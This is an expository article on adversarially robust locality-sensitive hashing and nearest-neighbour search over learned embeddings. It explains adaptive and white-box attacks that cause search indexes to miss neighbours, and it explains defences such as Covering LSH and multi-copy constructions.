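# Adversarially robust locality-sensitive hashing and nearest-neighbour search over learned embeddings

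## How similarity search over embeddings works and where it can be attacked

Similarity search finds the items in a large collection that are most like a given one. It is used for picture search in online shops, video recommendation and code assistants. *Vector Search for the Future* (Song and Zhou, 2026) describes collections that have grown from millions of items to billions and are heading for trillions. A neural network turns each item into an embedding, a vector of d numbers meant to lie close to the vectors of similar items, and the system usually compares these vectors rather than the pictures or sentences themselves. An index, a data structure built over the n stored vectors, finds the ones near a query without comparing the query with all of them.

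Adversarially robust similarity search is the study of how to keep search results correct when someone chooses inputs to make them wrong. An attacker might want to get a known picture past a filter, make a harmless one trigger it, or tie up the machine. Theorists prove results about the index and take the vectors as given, while machine-learning researchers attack the network that produces the vectors and mostly assume the lookup works.

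### From a sentence to a search result

A search engine for English Wikipedia can use a text network called Contriever to turn each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, which it stores in advance. When a user types a sentence, the same network turns it into a vector too. The index finds the stored vectors closest to that query, and the user sees the matching passages. Photo search works the same way with an image network. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of Wikipedia passages embedded with Contriever to test Faiss, Meta's open-source toolkit for vector search.

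Finding the closest stored vector requires a measure of distance or similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 1.41 apart. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For the same pair it is 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If the system first scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(theta), where theta is the angle, so both measures rank the stored vectors in the same order. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two bit strings differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2.

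The simplest search computes the distance from the query to every stored vector. For a million passages embedded in 768 dimensions, that takes 768 million multiplications per query. According to Douze and colleagues, skipping some vectors becomes worthwhile at around 10,000 vectors. Exact methods can search n points in the plane in about log n steps, but they quickly become less efficient as the dimension d grows. Har-Peled, Indyk and Motwani (2012) write in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor* that exact methods in high dimensions either need memory that grows like n raised to a power proportional to d or end up scanning nearly every point. Large systems therefore accept approximate answers.

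The usual formal version is the (c, r)-near-neighbour problem. Given a radius r and a factor c greater than 1, the index must return a stored point within distance cr of the query if some stored point lies within distance r. If none does, it may return nothing or any stored point within cr. For example, with angular distance, r = 20 degrees and c = 3, if a stored vector lies 15 degrees from the query, the index must return a stored vector within 60 degrees. Each index handles one radius, but Har-Peled and colleagues show how to find an approximate nearest neighbour by combining indexes for a range of radii, with an overhead of some logarithmic factors.

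A randomised index only has to succeed with a stated probability, and this guarantee applies to "any fixed query point". Here, "fixed" means that whoever chose the query knew nothing about the index's random choices. Most of the problems in this subject come from that assumption.

### Locality-sensitive hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which Indyk and Motwani introduced in 1998, relies on random hash functions under which close points share a hash value more often than far ones. A family of such functions is (r, cr, p1, p2)-sensitive if a function h drawn at random from it satisfies two conditions:

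- any two points within distance r get the same value with probability at least p1;
- any two points more than cr apart get the same value with probability at most p2.

The family is useful only if p1 is larger than p2.

For strings of d bits under Hamming distance, a locality-sensitive hash function can return the bit at one randomly chosen position. Two strings that differ in r positions have the same hash value with probability 1 − r/d, so p1 = 1 − r/d and p2 = 1 − cr/d. For 64-bit strings, this probability is 0.94 if they differ in 4 positions and 0.75 if they differ in 16.

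For embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers, *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) uses the sign of a random projection as the hash. The method draws a random vector a, with each coordinate from a normal distribution, and hashes u to 1 if the dot product of a and u is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. The hash records which side of a random hyperplane through the origin u lies on. Two vectors at angle theta get the same hash with probability 1 − theta/pi. This is because the hyperplane cuts the plane containing both vectors in a line through the origin, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The line separates the vectors exactly when it falls in the angle between them, which takes up theta out of a half-turn of pi.

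These signs also compress the vectors. Storing 256 signs takes 32 bytes, while storing 768 ordinary floating-point numbers takes about 3,000. The Hamming distance between two strings of signs can be used to estimate the angle between the original vectors. Vectors 20 degrees apart differ on average in 28 of the 256 positions. Instead of using random projections, some systems train a network to output the bits, which are then called a learned hash code.

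### Keys, tables and the exponent rho

A single hash is a weak filter, since the sign hash gives two vectors 60 degrees apart the same value with probability 2/3. The index therefore joins k independent hashes into a key, and two points share the key only if all k values agree. This lowers the agreement rate much more for far pairs than for close pairs, but it also misses more close pairs. To recover them, the index keeps L tables, each with its own randomly drawn key, and stores every point in every table. At query time it computes the query's L keys, collects the points in the L matching buckets, measures their true distances to the query and returns one within cr.

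Andoni and Indyk, in *Near-Optimal Hashing Algorithms for Approximate Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensions*, give the formula for the chance that two points meet in at least one table. If a single hash agrees with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

With sign hashes, k = 10 and L = 10, the numbers come out as follows.

| Angle | One hash agrees | Whole key agrees | Found in at least one table |
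|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.56 | more than 0.99 |
| 20° | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 40° | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Ten tables widen the gap from 0.89 versus 0.67 to 0.97 versus 0.16. Twenty tables would cut the misses at 20 degrees from about 2.5% to below 0.1%. However, they would also double the memory and raise the figure at 60 degrees to about 0.30, so more of the search time would be spent on distant vectors.

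How k and L should grow with the collection follows from a short calculation by Har-Peled and colleagues. Choose k so that a far point shares a given key with the query with probability at most 1/n. That requires p2^k = 1/n, or k = log n / log(1/p2), and each table then contributes at most one far point on average. With this k, a close point shares a given key with probability at least

p1^k = n^(−rho), where rho = log(1/p1) / log(1/p2).

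So with L = n^rho tables, the query and the close point are expected to meet once, and the probability that they meet in none of the tables is at most 1/e, about 0.37. The search stops after 3L candidates, and the probability that far points fill that quota is below 1/3. The total failure probability is therefore at most about 0.70, but ten independent copies of the index reduce it to about 0.03, because their failure probabilities multiply. A query takes about n^rho steps, and the index takes about n^(1+rho) space because each table holds a pointer to each of the n points. Rho lies between 0 and 1 because p1 is larger than p2.

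With a near angle of 20 degrees and a far angle of 60 degrees, rho is 0.29. Searching a million vectors then needs 35-bit keys and about 63 tables, which together store 63 million pointers. Each query examines fewer than 200 candidates instead of a million. The 10-bit keys in the table above would be too coarse, because even if all million vectors were at 90 degrees to the query, about 1,000 of them would land in each matching bucket.

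Bit sampling has an exponent rho of at most 1/c, so accepting answers at twice the radius (c = 2) gives a query time that grows roughly as the square root of n. For Euclidean distance, Andoni and Indyk give a hash family whose exponent approaches 1/c², or 0.25 at c = 2, but they call it mostly of theoretical interest because the gain appears only for very large n. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) notes that hash functions fitted to the stored data have a lower exponent than bit sampling for Hamming distance, 1/(2c − 1).

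### The indexes that most systems run

Most embeddings are not stored in a multi-table LSH index. Douze and colleagues leave that design out of Faiss because partitions learned from the data generally outperform it, and Song and Zhou write that LSH often needs long keys and many tables to reach high accuracy, which use a lot of memory.

A proximity-graph index links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at an entry point and repeatedly moves to a linked vector closer to the query, stopping when there is none. Song and Zhou judge that graphs generally offer the best trade-off between accuracy and speed when everything fits in memory, and a layered graph called HNSW is the most popular choice for medium-sized collections. A clustered index groups the vectors around centres and scans only the few clusters with centres closest to the query. With a million vectors in 1,000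 equal clusters, a search that opens ten clusters computes 11,000 distances, 1,000 to the centres and 10,000 to the vectors. A quantised index replaces each vector with a short code and estimates distances from the codes. One method cuts the vector into pieces and stores, for each piece, the number of the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Many systems combine clusters with codes.

None of these designs has equivalents of p1, p2 and rho that hold for arbitrary data, so a theorem about robust LSH does not carry over to a graph index. Developers judge these designs by benchmarks, mainly by recall, the share of the true nearest vectors that the index returns. Researchers still prove theorems about LSH because it has an exact probability of missing a neighbour, which lets them analyse attacks and defences precisely.

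### A moved embedding and a failed lookup

Douze and colleagues describe an "embedding contract" between the two halves of a search system. The network has to place items so that distance tracks the similarity people care about, and the index has to return what an exact search over those vectors would return. Either half can fail even when the other works correctly.

Suppose someone alters a photo so that its embedding lands far from the original's. The index correctly returns nothing, because no stored embedding is within distance r of the query, so measured recall stays at 100%. A search can also fail when the query's embedding is fine and a stored neighbour is well within r, but their hash keys don't match in any table. The user sees an empty page in both cases, but the fixes are different. More tables would help only with the missed keys, while the moved embedding calls for a better network.

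Here, "false negative" refers only to an error by the index, which occurs when the index returns nothing although a stored point lies within distance r of the query. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) uses the same definition and presents an attack designed to cause these errors.

A false match occurs when the system treats two inputs as similar because their embeddings or hashes agree, although people would call the inputs different. The LSH index above measures true distances before returning a result, so it never returns a vector beyond cr, and any false match must come from the embedding or from too wide a radius. A system that stores only short codes cannot check true distances, so two quite different embeddings can match on their codes alone. Anyone who can add items to a collection can also try to cause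 many wrong results at once by planting a hub, a stored vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries.

A slow query returns a correct answer but takes far longer than usual. According to Andoni and Indyk, a single query can take as long as a full scan in the worst case if an LSH index examines every point in the matching buckets, with no limit such as 3L. Some LSH variants never give a false negative, but their running time varies. Kapralov and colleagues think it entirely possible that an attacker could find queries that slow these variants down badly, but they don't study the question in their paper. Andoni and colleagues later cite that paper as if it had established the weakness, when it only raises the possibility.

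### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong output. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) note in their survey, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, that many successful attacks of this kind used the network's own weights and caused wrong classifications both in digital images and in the physical world.

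The standard tool is a gradient attack. The attacker picks a quantity to change, such as the distance between the embeddings of the altered photo and the original. Using the model's weights, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how this quantity responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, trims the total change back to an allowed size, and repeats. Moving the embedding away from that of the original hides a true match, and moving it towards that of someone else's photo creates a false one. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. If an output were a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, shifting every pixel by epsilon in the helpful direction would move the output by epsilon times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

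A network's Lipschitz constant, K, limits how far an embedding can move, because changing the input by epsilon moves the embedding by at most K times epsilon. If a photo's embedding lies 0.20 from its stored match and the search radius is 0.35, the embedding must move at least 0.15 to put the match out of range. When K is 5, that requires an input change of at least 0.03. A proof that no change below a stated size can alter the result for a given input is called a certificate. This one covers only the embedding, so the index could still miss the match.

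### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker fixes all queries before seeing any answer. The standard analysis of LSH covers this kind of attacker. In the worked example, the index misses a pair at 20 degrees with probability about 2.5%, taken over the random choice of hash functions. Those functions are fixed once the index is built, so some queries near a given stored point always miss it and the rest always find it. An oblivious attacker can pick one of the queries that miss only by luck.

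A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, the hash functions, or both. Anyone can download the weights of a published embedding model, but the hash functions come from random numbers that the service draws itself, so they can stay secret unless the software starts from a known seed. If they leak, a bit-sampling index is easy to defeat. The attacker takes a stored point and flips one sampled bit for each of the L keys, so that after at most L flips the altered point shares no key with the original. If L is no larger than r, the index cannot find the original when queried with the altered point, even though the two are within distance r, and in a sparse part of the collection it has nothing else to return. An index with a for-all guarantee protects against this. With high probability over the random choices made in building it, the index answers every possible query correctly, so even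 an attacker who knows the hash functions has no false negative to find.

An adaptive attacker chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Andoni and colleagues model this as a game. The attacker picks the dataset, then the algorithm draws its random bits and builds the index. In each of the Q rounds that follow, the attacker may use all previous queries and answers to choose the next query. The attacker may know the algorithm's code but not its random bits. The index is robust if, with high probability, it answers all Q queries correctly.

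Ordinary algorithms can make adaptive queries too. Har-Peled and colleagues use a near-neighbour index to cluster points, and their procedure later submits each returned point as a query, so its queries depend on earlier answers. Their algorithm therefore needs a stronger guarantee, which they get by running enough independent copies of the index to cover every query in a set fixed beforehand. An attacker need not stay within such a set. Each answer also reveals a little about the hash functions. If the index returns a stored point, at least one of that point's L keys matched the query's, and if it returns nothing while that point is within range, none did. Kapralov and colleagues prove that such answers can be enough for an attacker to cause a false negative in a standard LSH index.

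## Adaptive queries that make a standard LSH index miss near neighbours

A standard LSH index guarantees a false-negative probability below a small number delta, but only for a query chosen before the index draws its hash functions.

The default setting in the experiments of Kapralov and colleagues shows how many bad queries the finished index can still have. It uses bit sampling on n = 1,000 strings of d = 300 bits, with r = 30 and c = 2. Two strings 30 bits apart agree on a random bit with probability p1 = 0.9, and two strings 60 bits apart agree with probability p2 = 0.8. The usual formulas then give:

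- keys of k = 31 bits, because log 1,000 / log(1/0.8) is 30.96;
- an exponent rho of log(1/0.9) / log(1/0.8), about 0.47, which makes n^rho about 26;
- L = 105 tables, which is n^rho times a safety factor lambda, here 4, rounded up.

A query 30 bits from a stored string has the same key as that string in a given table with probability 0.9^31, or about 0.038. The expected number of matches over 105 tables is about 4, so lambda is roughly the expected number of tables in which the index finds a neighbour at distance r. The probability of no match in any table is (1 − 0.038)^105, or about 0.017.

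An oblivious attacker who submits random queries at distance 30 therefore needs about 60 of them to find one that the index misses. More than 10^41 strings lie exactly 30 bits from any given stored string. The index misses 1.7% of them on average, and an adaptive attacker needs to find only one of those misses.

The miss probability of 0.017 applies only when the query is independent of the sampled bit positions. Queries chosen using earlier answers are not independent of them, because those answers depend on the bit positions. The probability of a miss can then be as high as 1.

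Kapralov and colleagues point out that even an ordinary program keeps the guarantee only if it submits all its queries before any answers arrive. Their example is a classifier that gives a new item the label of the training item the index returns. Items drawn independently from a fixed source are safe queries, but someone who adjusts an item after seeing each label can find one that the index gets wrong.

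### The walk away from an isolated point

The adaptive attacker in the paper knows the stored strings and the parameters n, d, r, c and lambda, but not the sampled bit positions.

The attack starts from an isolated point z, a stored string at least 2cr away from every other stored string. For any query within cr of z, the index can return only z or nothing, so each answer shows whether any of the query's L keys still matches z's. The attacker wants a query within r of z for which no key matches.

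Flipping random bits of z usually takes too many flips to cause a false negative. In the default setting, about 4 keys still match after 30 flips, and the expected number falls to 0.1 after 60. The answer therefore normally changes from z to nothing at a distance between r and cr, where a miss doesn't count as a false negative. However, the attacker can learn something from which bit flip changes the answer.

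Suppose z is a string of twelve zeros and the index has three keys. Key A uses bits 2, 7 and 9, key B uses bits 4, 7 and 11, and key C uses bits 3, 5 and 12. The attacker starts at z and flips random bits one after another.

| Bits flipped so far | Keys that still match z | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | z |
| 4 | A, C | z |
| 4, 9 | C | z |
| 4, 9, 1 | C | z |
| 4, 9, 1, 5 | none | nothing |

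The answer changed when the attacker flipped bit 5. At least one key matched just before that flip and none did after it, so every key that was still matching must use bit 5. The attacker can't tell how many such keys there were or which other bits they use, and doesn't need to. The attacker returns to the starting string and flips only bit 5. This uses up one bit of distance and permanently removes at least one key, because later flips only touch bits where the query still agrees with z.

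In the next round, A and B still match. If the random flips are 11 and then 7, the first removes B and the second removes A, so the answer changes at bit 7. Flipping bit 7 without bit 11 also removes both, so the string with bits 5 and 7 flipped, at distance 2 from z, shares no key with z. Only 3 of the 66 possible pairs of bits have this effect, so a random pair would work less than 5% of the time.

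In their proof, Kapralov and colleagues start the first round at a random string at distance r − t from z, where t = 2e²(lambda + 1). The expected number of matching keys there is at most t/2, so with probability at least 1/2 there are no more than t. Each round removes at least one key and adds one bit of distance, so t rounds are enough to remove them all, and the query stays within distance r of z.

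Finding the bit by flipping one at a time can take up to about cr queries per round. A faster version of the attack uses binary search. The attacker flips enough random bits to reach distance cr and checks that the index returns nothing there. The attacker then queries the string halfway along that path, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats this until two adjacent strings on the path give different answers. This works because a key that has stopped matching can't match again further out, so the answer changes only once along the path. For a path of 60 bits, the search takes about six queries.

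### Conditions and query count

Kapralov and colleagues prove that the attack works under these conditions:

- every other stored point is at least 2cr from z;
- r is at least 28(ln n)³ and at most d/(28 ln n);
- c is at least 1 + (80 + 16 ln(lambda + 1))/ln n and at most ln n;
- lambda + 1 is at most 1/(8e²) times the smaller of r/ln n and n^(1/8).

With probability at least 1/4 − 1/n, the attack then uses O(lambda log(cr)) queries to find one within r of z for which the index returns nothing. Because delta falls exponentially as lambda grows, this bound is O(log(cr) log(1/delta)), while random search needs at least on the order of 1/delta queries. In the default setting, adding about 18 tables halves delta, which doubles the number of queries for random search but adds only a fixed amount to the theorem's bound for the adaptive attack.

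A success probability of 1/4 is enough in practice, because the attacker can try again on the same index. Apart from a 1/n chance that the index drew unusual keys, success depends on the attacker's own random choices, so ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 94% of the time. The attacker can also recognise success, because z is known and an empty answer to a query within distance r of z is a false negative.

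The isolation condition is reasonable for random data. If d is at least 48 ln n, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n, every pair among n random strings differs in at least d/4 bits, so every stored string is isolated when 2cr is below d/4. An attacker who controls the data can add an isolated point to it. Andoni and colleagues, whose model allows this, note that the attack relies on such structure in the dataset.

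The numerical conditions are much harder to meet, and the default setting falls far short of them. With n = 1,000, the theorem needs r to be at least about 9,200, while the experiments use 30. The condition on lambda is even stricter. For lambda = 4, it requires about 6 × 10^19 stored strings, and with that many strings r must be at least 2.6 million and d more than 3 billion. No real search system uses values this large. The theorem shows how the work the attack requires grows, but only experiments can show whether the attack works at ordinary sizes.

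At ordinary index sizes, the adaptive attack can be slower than random search. In the default setting, a round takes about eight queries and an attacker who starts at z can run at most 30 rounds, or about 240 queries, while random search needs about 60. The adaptive attack becomes faster when the index has more tables. With lambda = 8, the miss probability is about 0.0003 and random search needs roughly 3,400 queries, while the adaptive attack still takes at most about 240.

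### Experiments on synthetic and real data

Kapralov and colleagues first varied one parameter at a time on synthetic data, running each setting 1,000 times with new hash functions in every run. They used random strings and a dataset of copies of the all-zero string, which is the easiest target because no other string can interfere with the attack. The attack worked best when it started at z itself, so they started there by default instead of at distance r − t.

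The number of stored strings had little effect on the attack's success. The factor c mattered only when it was small, because a string at distance cr then often still shares a key with z, and the round fails. Success also dropped when r was small or lambda was large. The number of keys that a random string at distance r shares with z grows in proportion to lambda, and the attacker has only r flips to remove them all.

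In the default setting, each key uses about a tenth of the 300 bits, so any flip removes about a tenth of the matching keys, and a flip chosen by the attack removes at least one more key than that. At that rate, eliminating 105 keys takes about 24 flips, which is within the allowance of 30. With lambda = 8 there are 209 keys, and eliminating them takes about 30 flips, so the attack should start to fail around there. Extra tables can therefore stop this attack, though they use more memory. Kapralov and colleagues acknowledge that with enough tables there are no false negatives at all.

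The second experiment added real data, with lambda = 4, c = 2 and r set to 15% of d. The three real datasets were:

- MNIST, with 10,000 images of handwritten digits as strings of 784 bits, one per pixel;
- MSWeb, with 10,000 visitors to Microsoft's website and one bit for each of 294 paths they might have visited;
- Mushroom, with 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, each with 22 features encoded in 116 bits.

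The attack was less effective on these than on random strings. For most of the datasets in the experiment, it could reliably get an empty answer only at distances well beyond r, where missing z is not an error. Results for the real datasets fell between those for random strings and those for a second synthetic set of sparse strings, in which each bit is 1 with probability 1/15.

Kapralov and colleagues attribute this to sparsity and a lack of isolated points, and the distances in both datasets support their explanation. Two of the sparse synthetic strings differ in about 37 bits on average, while r is 45, so a query close to z is usually close to many other strings too. In the Mushroom data, two descriptions that differ in a feature differ in two bits, so no pair can be more than 44 bits apart, whereas isolation would require about 70. When z has neighbours, the index can return one of them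 instead of z, so the attacker can no longer reliably tell whether z's keys match.

The tested index may also have been easier to attack than a full one because it kept only one string per bucket. A standard index keeps them all, so it has more candidates to return when z drops out.

None of these datasets contains neural network embeddings, and the results don't transfer directly to such embeddings. The attack depends on bit sampling, where flipping a bit affects only the keys that use it. With the sign hashes common for dense vectors, changing one coordinate shifts every dot product a little, so a changed answer doesn't identify a single bit that the attacker can reuse. An attacker who submits photos also can't set the embedding directly and would have to find a photo that produces the right one. Graph indexes have no keys to eliminate, and they miss neighbours when the search stops too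 early. Adaptive attacks on these systems may well exist, but neither the theorem nor the experiments provide one.

Kapralov and colleagues recommend indexes without false negatives for sensitive applications. They also tested two ways of protecting an ordinary LSH index.

### Two defences with limited memory

Both defences keep many independent copies of the index and consult a random few of them for each query. One follows a construction by Cherapanamjeri and Nelson, and the other uses differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that they reveal little about the hash functions. Both have proofs of robustness against adaptive attackers, but the proofs only hold if the defences use a lot of memory. To test them with less, Kapralov and colleagues compared each defence with plain LSH indexes on random strings, using the same total number of hash functions.

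These defences pick copies at random, so the same query can fail once and succeed the next time. The researchers therefore took each query the attack had found, submitted it another 100 times, and counted how often the answer was empty.

The first defence resisted the attack better than plain LSH with the same number of hash functions, and often better than plain LSH with more. The attack found fewer false-negative queries, and those it found rarely returned nothing in half or more of the repeats.

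The privacy-based defence had the opposite problem. It counts how many of the sampled copies found a point and how many did not, adds random noise to both counts, and returns nothing if the second noisy count is larger. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so even if ten sampled copies all found a point, the defence would return nothing about 8% of the time. The attacker therefore saw far more false negatives than with plain LSH, even for queries close to z. Most were caused by the noise, though, and fewer than half of the queries the attacker found returned nothing in at least 10% of repeats.

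Kapralov and colleagues prefer the first defence unless the application can tolerate many more failures on ordinary queries. They tested only against an attack written for a plain index. An attacker who knew about the copies could, for example, repeat each query and average the answers.

### A related attack on furthest-neighbour search

Other randomised search structures have the same weakness. Furthest-neighbour search, which is useful for detecting outliers and for some kinds of clustering, must return a stored point whose distance from the query is at least 1/c of the largest. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (Banihashem, Giliberti and colleagues, 2026) gives an attack on the best-known structure for this problem, which Piotr Indyk published in 2003.

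Indyk's structure draws N random vectors with normally distributed coordinates, where N is about n^(1/c²) up to logarithmic factors. For a query q, it considers the dot product of every random vector with q − p for every stored point p. It keeps the pairs with the largest absolute dot products (a constant times N of them), measures the true distances from q to their points, and returns the furthest point. This works for a fixed query because a longer difference q − p tends to produce larger dot products. It fails if q − p points in the same direction as one of the random vectors. The dot product of a random vector with a fixed unit vector is usually around 1, but with a unit vector in its own direction it equals the random vector's length, which is about the square root of d.

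In the attack's dataset, half of the points are copies of (−1, ..., −1) and half are copies of (1, ..., 1), so the two groups are 2√d apart. The attacker starts the query at the first group and moves it a short distance along the first random vector, forwards or backwards depending on which way the second group lies. The query is still close to the first group, but the dot products for that group are now the largest. Its copies fill every candidate slot, and the structure returns a point right next to the query.

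In the formal result, the query moves only d^0.01 from the first group, while the second group is more than √d away, so the structure fails for every c below d^0.49/2. But because the step is so small, the proof needs more than 10^77 dimensions.

A longer step works at ordinary sizes. With a million points in 768 dimensions and c = 2, N is about 120. If the query moves 14 units, the dot products for the near group are about 390, while those of the other random vectors with the far group reach only about 180. The first random vector also gives the far group large values, but the direction of the step keeps them below those of the near group. The structure returns a point 14 units away when the furthest is about 56 units away, a factor of 4 instead of the guaranteed 2.

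Banihashem and colleagues prove a white-box attack, although they present it as a failure under adaptive queries. Their construction uses the first random vector directly, and they give no procedure for learning that vector from answers. The attack on LSH is stronger in this respect because it needs only the answers.

Their replacement has a for-all guarantee, so it holds even against an attacker who sees the random vectors. It does this with a number of independent copies roughly proportional to d. Up to logarithmic factors, a query takes

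min(d · n^(1/c²), n^(2/c²) + d)

steps. The first option keeps the approximation factor c, and the second loosens it slightly to c(1 + epsilon). The dependence on n in the first option is the same as in Indyk's structure. An abstract by Banihashem and colleagues for the ICML 2026 conference gives a faster time of n^(1/c²) + d, but the August 2026 version of the paper replaces it with the formula above.

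For a million points in 768 dimensions with c = 2, the two options take about 24,000 and 1,800 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier method for adaptive queries takes about n + d steps, or roughly a million.

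## Guarantees that hold even when the attacker knows the hash functions

With enough tables, an LSH index has no false negatives left to find, even for an attacker who knows which bits it samples.

Pagh (2015) points out in *Covering LSH* that for bit sampling it is enough to consider sets of differing positions, because whether a neighbour shares a key with the query depends only on where the two differ. In the default setting of the experiments by Kapralov and colleagues, with 300 bits and a radius of 30, there are about 1.7 × 10^41 such sets. A random table samples none of the 30 positions in a given set with probability 0.038. The neighbour is missed if every table samples at least one of them, which has probability below 10^−43 with 2,560 tables. Summing over all the sets (a union bound) shows that the probability of a miss for any set is below 1%. So with 2,560 random tables, there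 would very probably be no query at that distance that an attacker could use to cause a miss. The 105 tables in the experiments missed 1.7% of queries at that distance.

Pagh's own construction needs far fewer tables and removes the remaining 1%, because it chooses the sampled positions jointly instead of at random for each table.

### Covering LSH

The construction for strings of d bits and radius r has three steps:

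1. Give each of the d positions a random vector of r + 1 bits.
2. For each nonzero vector v of r + 1 bits, build a mask. The mask reads a position if that position's vector and v have a 1 in common in an odd number of places, and ignores the position otherwise.
3. Build one table per mask, using the bits that the mask reads as the key.

For r = 3 there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 masks. Suppose a query differs from a stored string in three positions, whose vectors are 1100, 0110 and 0001. The mask for v = 1110 shares an even number of 1s with each vector (two, two and zero), so it ignores all three positions, and the query and the stored string have the same key in that table.

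Some mask always does this. There are 16 possible vectors v, and each requirement that v share an even number of 1s with a given vector keeps at least half of the vectors that remain. Three requirements therefore leave at least two vectors. One is 0000, which has no mask, but any other gives a mask that works. This holds for any choice of random vectors, so even a white-box attacker who knows all the masks cannot cause a false negative.

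The random vectors affect only speed. A mask ignores any given position with probability 1/2. If a stored string differs from the query in ten positions, a mask ignores all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the expected number of tables, out of 15, in which the two share a key is about 0.015. At distance 4, just outside the radius, the expected number is 0.94.

Pagh gives an example with 2^30 strings of 128 bits, r = 10 and c = 3. The index needs 2,047 masks, with one table for each mask, and a query meets fewer than 1,024 far strings on average. Standard LSH with the same number of tables and the same filtering of far strings would miss a neighbour at distance 10 with probability 2.7%. Both indexes need a lot of memory because their 2,047 tables, with about a billion entries each, hold a total of about 2.2 trillion pointers.

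The number of masks doubles each time r grows by 1. Pagh shows that this growth is nearly unavoidable for masks that read half the positions, because any such family needs more than 2^r masks. For larger radii, the index splits the positions into groups. If 30 differences fall into eight groups, at least one group contains at most three, so 15 masks per group are enough. This gives 120 tables in the default setting above, slightly more than the 105 in the experiments.

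The drawback is weaker filtering. A string 60 bits from the query shares a key with it in about 2.5 of the 120 tables on average, compared with 0.1 of the 105 ordinary tables. This hardly matters with random strings, because they are about 150 bits apart and a query shares a key with only about nine of the 1,000. But the search becomes slow if many strings lie just beyond distance cr. In general, Pagh's method for large distances multiplies the query-time exponent by at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

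*Scalability and Total Recall with Fast CoveringLSH* (Pham and Pagh, 2016) reduces the time to compute L keys from about dL to d + L log L steps. In the paper's experiments, this version was comparable to traditional hashing methods, and often better, for radii up to 20.

Later work removed most of the theoretical overhead. *Optimal Las Vegas Approximate Near Neighbors in ℓp* (Wei, 2018) reports that a 2017 construction by Ahle matched bit sampling's exponent of 1/c for all radii. Wei extends the result to Euclidean distance, with an exponent approaching 1/c², or 1/(2c² − 1) when the hash functions are fitted to the data. These match the best exponents for indexes that can miss neighbours.

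Wei's construction covers a low-dimensional space with overlapping balls and stores each point under every ball that contains it. The builder checks that any two close points share a ball and draws new balls if the check fails. To handle more dimensions, the index cuts vectors into short pieces in many different ways, so that for any two close points, at least one way of cutting spreads their difference almost evenly over the pieces.

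These exponents apply to very large collections. In the version with exponent 1/c², the extra term shrinks roughly like (log n)^(−1/5), which is still about 0.5 for a billion points. For c = 2, the extra term is then larger than 1/c² itself, which is 0.25, unless its constant factor is small.

### Slow queries

Covering LSH is proven to find every neighbour for any query, but the bound on its speed, which relies on an average of 0.015 shared keys, assumes that whoever chose the query did not know the random vectors. Covering LSH is a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its answers are always correct but its running time depends on its random choices. An LSH index that stops after a fixed number of candidates is a Monte Carlo algorithm, which has a fixed time limit but can give a wrong answer.

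Cherapanamjeri and Nelson (2020), in *On Adaptive Distance Estimation*, write that the expected query time of Las Vegas indexes is small only when queries do not depend on earlier answers. This identifies a gap in the proof but does not demonstrate an attack.

A white-box attacker who can also add items can easily construct an attack. In Pagh's example, a mask selects about 64 of the 128 positions. The attacker picks a query and inserts a million strings that agree with it at those positions but differ in more than 30 of the others. All of them land in the query's bucket, so the index has to compute up to a million distances and reject the strings.

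The damage is limited if the index checks each stored string at most once, because the search then takes little longer than a full scan plus the table lookups. But if the operator adds a time limit to keep the service responsive, false negatives return because, as Wei notes, cutting off a Las Vegas search turns it into a Monte Carlo one.

### Enough copies for every possible query

Cherapanamjeri and Nelson's method, the basis of the first defence that Kapralov and colleagues tested, can also protect the running time. It keeps many independent copies of the data structure and consults a few at random. Its guarantee requires enough copies that most are right on every possible query. If each copy has a fixed time limit and counts as wrong when it exceeds it, the limit holds for every query.

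About d copies are enough because the number of queries grows exponentially with d, while the probability of too many copies failing falls exponentially with the number of copies. Suppose each copy is right on a given query with probability 0.9, and at most a quarter of the m copies may fail. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events strays from its average, gives

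P(more than a quarter fail) ≤ e^(−0.0923m),

where 0.0923 = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9). There are 2^d binary queries, so by the union bound the probability that any of them has too many failures is at most 2^d × e^(−0.0923m). This falls below 1 once m exceeds d × ln 2 / 0.0923, or about 7.5d. For d = 768, that is about 5,770 copies, and 50 more bring the probability below 1%. The total is roughly 5,800, each one a complete index.

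The constant depends on how many copies may fail. An LSH index checks true distances, so a search succeeds if just one of the consulted copies finds a neighbour. Allowing more failures saves memory but makes each search consult more copies:

| Copies that may fail on any one query | Copies needed for d = 768 | Copies consulted for a miss probability below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 5,800 | 10 |
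| half | 1,050 | 20 |
| all but one | 234 | all 234 |

In the last row, the search checks every copy and never misses. The guarantees in the other rows hold even if the attacker knows every hash function in every copy, provided the attacker cannot predict which copies the next search will check. An attacker who knew which ten copies would be checked next could look for a query on which all ten fail.

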